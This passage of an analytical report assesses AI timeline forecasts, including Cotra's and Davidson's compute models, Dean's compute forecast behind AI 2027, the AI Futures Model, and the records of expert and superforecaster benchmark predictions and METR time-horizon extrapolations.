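To find k, they compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes within the same generation, which share data and algorithms. The average k over three generations was 0.168. At the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives annual progress of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six-fold. This is twice the rate in Alexander's comparison. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot, as the results for each generation show.

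| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their overall range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, gives an estimate of 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

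The central estimates are all far above 1.3×, so Cotra's figure was very probably too low, but the size of her error is much less certain. Over five years, it was about 65-fold if the true rate is 3× and about 2,100-fold if it is 6×. The bottom of the range would mean that algorithms did not improve at all and that her 1.3× was too high. The estimates are also not fully independent, since three of the five authors work at Epoch AI, the source of the 3× figure.

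A deeper problem is that the rate may depend on scale. An improved algorithm might save a lot of compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and very little in one of 10²¹. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, so they assumed the saving is the same at every scale. Multiplying physical compute by a single algorithmic factor requires the same assumption. If it is false, some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs, and that progress would slow if the runs stopped growing.

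The effect on dates is large. The next table applies the simple formula to a twelve-order-of-magnitude gap.

| Growth in physical compute | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 |
| 2.8× | 3.0× | 13 |
| 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 |
| 3.6× | 6× | 9 |
| 3.6× | 50× | 5 |

Correcting only the algorithmic rate removes nine of the 22 years, and correcting only physical compute removes four. The date in the last row, 2025, has already passed, so either that row's rate or the threshold must be wrong.

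### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). They are easier to check than Cotra's because they cover the near future and do not use a threshold.

Dean multiplies three growth rates to forecast the leading AI company's compute. The first is chip efficiency, which grows 1.35× a year, continuing a trend measured by Epoch AI. The second is chip production, which grows 1.65× a year and is limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects manufacturers to roughly double their capacity for both each year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Together, these two rates make the world's stock of AI compute grow about 2.25× a year. The third is the leading company's share of that stock, which grows 1.5×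 a year, so its own compute grows 3.4× a year, or about 39-fold in three years.

For illustration, Dean assumed that the leading company would be OpenAI, so his figures can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's capacity and with the spending figures in the previous section. His entry for the end of 2025 is a 9% share of the global stock, using his figure of 18 million H100-equivalents.

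| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI chip output, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2× | about 2.5× a year |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 460,000 | 400,000 |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) |

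The spending forecasts have two values because two of Dean's own tables differ.

These are good results, although Dean published the 2025 figures less than a year ahead. His forecast for OpenAI's compute was close partly because two errors nearly cancelled. He started about 15% too high, then assumed growth of roughly 3.5× during 2025, while Epoch's estimates imply 4.25×.

The growth in each company's share of world compute was the riskiest of Dean's three rates, and it was probably too low. He put OpenAI's share at 5% at the end of 2024 and Anthropic's at 4%. If both had grown 1.5×, their combined share would have been 13.5% by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates 15–20%, although it may not count world compute the same way Dean did.

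Dean was less accurate about how a company divides its compute, which he called "a best guess not an informed forecast". He estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and 4% for research experiments. Epoch reports that most of it went to experiments. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Dean counts reinforcement learning as training and lists generating synthetic data separately.

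The error also affected Dean's forecast of the size of individual models. He projected that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be finished by May 2025. GPT-4.5 probably used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 probably used less, so for OpenAI the projection was around five times too high. He forecast the company's total compute well, but forecasting its largest model required one more factor, which he got wrong.

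### Letting AI speed up the research

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model lets growth rates change, whereas the models described so far take them as fixed inputs. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including those involved in designing chips and algorithms. That raises the growth rate of effective compute, which allows AI to do more tasks.

Davidson's most important additional input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. Another input is the return on research effort. With his starting value of 1.25, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so research input that grows 2.4× a year makes software about 3× more efficient each year. Once AI does most of the research, more effective compute also increases research input,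 which makes software more efficient and raises effective compute again.

The model forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040 with the parameters Davidson chose. Alexander cites a median of 2043, ten years earlier than his figure for Cotra's model. He also reports that Crox got 2030 using Epoch's newer growth rates, and he takes this as a sign that the model works well once its growth rates are right.

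The new growth rates explain only part of Crox's revision, because he also lowered the threshold. He judged that AI systems from 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis cut the requirement for full automation 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth in future. The lower threshold had the larger effect, and it rests on the 2.5% estimate, which he admitted is hard to support with data.

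Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 as a successor to the models behind AI 2027 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Instead of using the comparison with the brain, they extrapolate METR's time horizons and guess how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. After that milestone, the model follows "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, the compute available for experiments limits how much research speeds up when coding gets faster.

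In Kokotajlo's version, the forecast date depends most on the shape of the time-horizon trend. He prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and it gives an Automated Coder in 2029. A plain exponential gives 2034, or 2030 with the doubling time of about four months seen in recent data.

The assumed effect of AI on research matters nearly as much. With median parameters, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues break down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

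| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up of research by AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The first row includes corrections for two mistakes in the old model, which left out diminishing returns and had a bug in how it filled in values between the present and the milestone. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. In January 2026 they corrected the published comparison again, which moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder slightly later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also published a post that month to clear up misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

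What happens after full automation depends mainly on whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed at which AI advances research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. At these rates, ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first in the AI 2027 model and 26 times as long in the new one. The new model also includes growing compute, which shortens the doubling times. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling faster than the last.

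No one can test that ratio yet, and even AI's current effect on research is hard to measure. In a company survey, Anthropic researchers said AI had more than doubled their productivity, but METR found separately that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Can such a model produce any date?

A model with this many adjustable inputs can produce almost any date within a few decades. Crox shifted the date from Davidson's model by ten years, and Kokotajlo's group shifted the date from their own model by five, both with changes they could defend. A modeller who already has a date in mind could choose reasonable-looking inputs that produce it, perhaps without noticing. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

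Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the structure of Cotra's model. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no projection from 1900 could have accounted for the invention of the aeroplane. Alexander thinks this has not happened so far, and that compute and measurable efficiency gains have driven progress much as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was nonetheless right that her dates were too late. He had argued that researchers would find better methods sooner if existing ones looked likely to take until the 2050s.

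Modellers reply that separate inputs make a forecast easier to correct. Cotra's spending, price and algorithm figures could be compared with data within a few years, whereas a bare forecast of "2050" cannot be checked until then. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar case for writing assumptions down, though they admit that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo also said in advance that he would expect earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later dates if it only doubled or grew less.

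The record partly supports them. Hobbhahn found Cotra's weakest input within about two years, and Dean's production and spending figures could be checked within one. But the easily checked inputs are mostly physical, and forecasters have estimated those fairly well. Algorithmic progress is still uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and the threshold can't be checked until AI reaches it.

A modeller who checks a forecast early may still not fix the right input. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI about a decade earlier and gave a 35% chance of it arriving by 2036. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in the field.

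Hobbhahn's remedy was to enter distributions instead of single values, and the AI Futures Model does this. The resulting ranges are very wide. After adjusting the model's output for possible errors, Lifland gave an 80% interval of 2027 to 2085 for the Automated Coder.

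## Forecasts of benchmark scores by experts and forecasters

The simplest way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do is to ask people. An organiser names a benchmark and a date, each participant gives a best guess and often a range, and the organiser takes the median as the group's forecast. Participants can use a trend or a model, and can also allow for things it leaves out, such as whether a company will publish its results.

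Enough time has passed to check forecasts from four exercises of this kind. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and reviewed the second year's results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together experts and superforecasters, who are people with proven records in earlier forecasting. FRI scored the first questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

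Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed their answers. Since 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters.

| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: 60–70 forecasters, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
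| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| XPT: 169 experts and superforecasters, June–October 2022 | MATH | 21.4% / 9.3% chance | Happened |
| | MMLU | 25% / 7.2% chance | Happened |
| | QuALITY | 43.5% / 20.1% chance | Happened |
| | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% / 2.3% chance | Happened |
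| | Cost of largest training run, 2024 | $60 million / $35 million | About $60 million already in 2023 |
| AI Digest: 421 people, around the end of 2024 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
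| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

In the XPT rows, the experts' figure comes before the superforecasters', and each "chance" is the probability that the group gave to the actual result.

### Steinhardt's contest

MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When its creators published it in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, and accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. Hypermind's forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. A model reached 50.3% in June 2022, so nearly all the progress the forecasters expected over four years happened in less than one year.

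That model was Google's Minerva, and its developers announced the score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The size of the miss is therefore partly due to timing, but Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) pointed out that the forecasters had also considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

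The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If four forecasts are calibrated and independent, the chance of two or more misses is

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4(0.1)(0.9^3) \approx 5\%$$

However, both misses involved language models. If those two forecasts always succeed or fail together, the chance rises to about 11%.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some intervals too narrow. The limit does not explain the MATH miss. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt had also paid to predict MATH scores, worked without the limit, and 50.3% was still around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

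In 2021, Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress. In July 2022, after Minerva's release, he published forecasts for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median for MMLU was about 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two published models would already give 74.2%.

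GPT-4 set the MMLU record. One forecaster who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outsiders were therefore trying to predict some results that had already been achieved privately.

### The 2022 tournament

XPT participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. On the four AI questions for which the table lists a "chance", experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Scored as yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

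All four results depended on progress in language models, so multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate how surprising it was that all of them happened. But the probability of all four can't be higher than that of the least likely one, and superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 only a 2.3% chance.

Part of the gap between the groups may come from timing. Minerva came out close to the first-round deadline, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it in time. Superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, only 5 points above Minerva's score. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but remained more pessimistic than the experts.

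The forecasts of training costs were worse. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar and FRI compared them with Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million. Superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, little more than half the 2023 estimate. For 2030, both groups predicted only $100–180 million. The top of that range is about 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Cotra objected in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

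One team of participants explained its low forecast by observing that costs seemed stuck around $10 million, because AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same. Another calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost $0.2–1.5 billion to stay on the trend published in 2018, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The participants were right that the 2018 trend, which AlphaGo Zero had made too steep, had failed. But they replaced it with almost no growth: superforecasters gave a range of 6–11% for the annual increase in spending. The comparison with AlphaZero, a system similar to AlphaGo Zero, had made costs look flat.

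Other participants expected budget cuts, cheaper computation and a shortage of training data to hold spending down. Discussion made the experts less accurate, because they started with much higher cost forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament.

FRI also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither across the 38 questions. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits both algorithms, but assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for the MATH benchmark.

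### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest's participants came much closer on benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning engineering problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the best published score was 1.13. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also almost exactly right. Forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), 13 too low on OSWorld (computer use) and 20 too low on Cybench (computer security).

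The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right because it mixed two groups whose errors went in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. Eli Lifland, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, counts 138 people on the leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

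Participants could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The intervals are many people's answers to the same five questions, so they provide far less evidence than 684 forecasts on separate questions would. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the interval figures may use the older value.

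The survey's largest miss was on the annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The outcome was almost twice the median forecast, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained it. Participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

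Forecasters in the survey also predicted OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three changes happened, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

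### The expert panel

LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are more recent, but one has already proved too low. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

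However, a reader noted that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and luck is more likely to raise the best score when several models take the test. The experts' forecast was clearly too low for this question, which resolves on the highest score, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about how much they underestimated programming ability.

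In April and May 2026, FRI collected forecasts of the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise from 1.5 hours was 84% of the increase the experts expected by December.

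The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months from the survey's opening. With the four-month doubling time seen in more recent data, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The final outcome isn't known yet, but it can't fall below 3.1 hours, so the forecast can be at most slightly too high, while it could be too low by an unknown amount.

### Why scores are hard to forecast

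Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve over time. They stay low while almost every problem is too hard, rise quickly once models can solve typical problems, and flatten when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. A common formula is

$$s(x) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where s is the score, x is time or some measure of capability, c is the ceiling, m is the point at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the steepness. The score rises at a rate of ks(1 − s/c). If the ceiling is 100%, a model at 50% gains points almost four times as fast as one at 7%.

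Early benchmark scores are very little help in predicting when scores will start to rise steeply. Forecasts that extend the early scores in a straight line will be too low, and extending the steep part the same way will soon give forecasts that are too high.

Log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), turn an S-curve with a 100% ceiling into a straight line, so measuring progress in log-odds would remove the problem if the curve's shape were its only cause. The last two columns give the forecast gain as a share of the actual gain.

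| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Share in points | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% | 26% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 56% | 54% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 52% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% | 207% |

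Because of the S-curve, the error on MATH looks larger in percentage points than in log-odds, but even in log-odds the forecasters expected only a quarter of the actual progress. For MMLU, Cybench and OSWorld, the error is nearly the same in both measures, so the S-curve doesn't explain why those forecasters underestimated the speed of progress.

Starting values were another source of error. Some participants worked from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already scored about 72%. On FrontierMath, the 24% starting value came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but forecasts were judged against Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best result was 18.7%.

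The effect on revenue is easier to measure. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the number they saw by a growth factor, the error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \underbrace{\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{\text{starting value}} \times \underbrace{\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}}_{\text{growth}} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40$$

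The old starting value therefore accounts for nearly half the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She predicted about $17 billion and wrote on her blog, *Planned Obsolescence*, that she had probably multiplied the starting value by a growth factor. Revenue still grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the two- to threefold growth many participants had extrapolated.

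Several participants expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90%. They reasoned that benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores start rising steeply, and that companies were working hard on this one. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept the score near 80%, since other analyses estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty and models had collectively solved 87% of them.

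An OpenAI audit from February 2026 makes faulty problems a more likely explanation. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This could help them pass even a faulty test, which would explain how models together had solved more than 84%.

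Forecasters also have to guess what companies will publish. Many expected developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 problems it ran, the 82% in the table. Others who forecast low scores mostly argued that the problems were hard, without extending the past trend.

A benchmark's rules and tasks can also affect whether a forecast turns out to be right. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. One of the benchmark's creators argued that such scores should not count because the human test-takers had no calculators. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after forecasters had made their predictions.

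### Has the bias shrunk?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated language models, while the AI Digest's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters may have learned, but the AI Digest also asked a different group, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of its participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. By contrast, LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expects it around 2050. LEAP's experts underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro only about a year after the AI Digest's participants made their much better forecasts.

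Forecast accuracy may also depend on a benchmark's starting score. MATH started at 7% and LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems at about the same level. Progress along an S-curve is hardest to predict at that stage. Most of the AI Digest's benchmarks started much further along the curve. The exception was FrontierMath, which started at 2%, and forecasts of it made before o3 were too low.

Machine-learning researchers' forecasts show little sign of steady improvement over time. Cotra and Piper describe surveys in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked these researchers to forecast AI milestones. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably calibrated overall, though they underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics. In mid-2022, researchers expected it to be years before AI could do tasks such as writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT or GPT-4 could do them within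 months.

Individuals' records are mixed. Steinhardt underestimated progress in his 2021 forecasts. His 2022 forecasts were well calibrated, but he made only two and had already seen Minerva. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software-engineering forecasts "much too conservative".

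The evidence is consistent with some improvement among people who follow AI closely, but it doesn't show whether individual forecasters improved or better forecasters took part. Testing that would require the same people to forecast similar benchmarks year after year. The AI Digest's second round, which closed on 25 January 2026, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on productivity. It will provide a better comparison if many of the 2025 participants took part again.

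### Experts and superforecasters

Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did in the XPT, but knowledge of AI may not be the reason. On climate technology, experts were less accurate than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

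In both fields, experts expected faster progress than forecasters did. This made the experts more accurate where technology advanced quickly and less accurate elsewhere. Over all 38 questions, FRI found the two groups about equally accurate, and both much more accurate than educated members of the public.

The difference between superforecasters and experts on AI has not lasted, at least on time horizons. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030. Superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, 2047, was also slightly earlier than the experts'.

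### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

In the XPT, FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. If people who forecast benchmarks well had also shared a view about the distant future, that would have been a reason to take the view more seriously. Most of the resolved questions were not about AI, so FRI could easily have missed a link specific to AI.

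The AI Digest survey was a more direct test of whether forecasters' accuracy was related to when they expected human-level machine intelligence. Participants who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, came 10th and 16th of 413, so expecting it early did not prevent them from forecasting accurately. But few participants expected it after 2040, so the survey can't show how people with such views would have done.

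Lifland suggested that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the participants' median date. That inference fails if high scores are weak evidence that a system can do useful work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for much later dates than Lifland, and Epoch AI attributes their disagreement largely to how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI. Two people who make the same benchmark forecasts can therefore disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

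XPT participants' answers contain a similar gap. Hadshar and FRI entered the superforecasters' estimates of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year of more than 15% growth in world output. The superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75%. With the experts' estimates, the model gave 65%, while the experts themselves said 16%. Both groups evidently had reasons for doubt that the model does not include, and those reasons cannot be checked against their forecasting record on MATH or MMLU.

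## Extending trends in task length and capability indices

Forecasters can also extrapolate from repeated measurements of capability instead of relying on opinion. A single benchmark is a poor basis for this because it saturates within a few years. METR's time horizon stays useful for longer because it places models on a scale of task length, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does so because it combines scores from many benchmarks.

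### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, defined at a 50% success rate.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. The suite they studied has 228 tasks, and the longest takes a human about 30 hours.

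Each model then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, and at p = 0.8 it is ln 4, so the two horizons are

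$$H_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad H_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$$

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and a model usually finishes much faster. A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

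METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

### A backtest

METR's readers extend the trend in horizons as they would one in training compute, with a straight line through the logarithms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for 5 February 2026, 346 days later, is

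$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes}$$

or 3.2 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and METR's value for it is 11 hours 59 minutes. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8.

The forecast was too low because it assumed slower growth than occurred. Between the two models, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. Uncertainty in the starting value can't explain a miss of that size, because even the top of METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) leads to a forecast of only 5.6 hours.

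Kwa and colleagues had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling roughly every four months. Extrapolating at that rate gives 7.2 hours. But a forecaster in March 2025 had good reason to hesitate to use the faster rate, since it was based on little more than a year of models and the slower one on six years.

The next table compares several doubling times. The last column is for forecasts of GPT-6 Astra's horizon that start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. As before, F is the factor error.

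| Doubling time | Models and suite behind it | Claude Opus 4.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-6 Astra, from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, old suite | 3.2 h (F = 0.27) | 14 h (F = 0.34) |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old suite | 4.3 h (0.36) | 17 h (0.44) |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new suite | 6.3 h (0.52) | 24 h (0.60) |
| 4 months | Since 2024, as seen in March 2025 | 7.2 h (0.60) | 27 h (0.67) |
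| 109 days | Since 2024, old suite | 9.0 h (0.75) | 32 h (0.81) |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new suite | 14.8 h (1.23) | 48 h (1.21) |

The good results for Claude Opus 4.6 depend a lot on hindsight. METR published the 89-, 109-, 131- and 165-day figures on 29 January 2026, a week before the model's release, and had fitted them to models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The data used to fit them therefore already included most of the growth that they seem to predict.

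GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because none of these fits includes a model from 2026. The 89-day rate did well, with a forecast about 20% too high after more than nine months. The forecast from the seven-month rate was about a third of the actual value.

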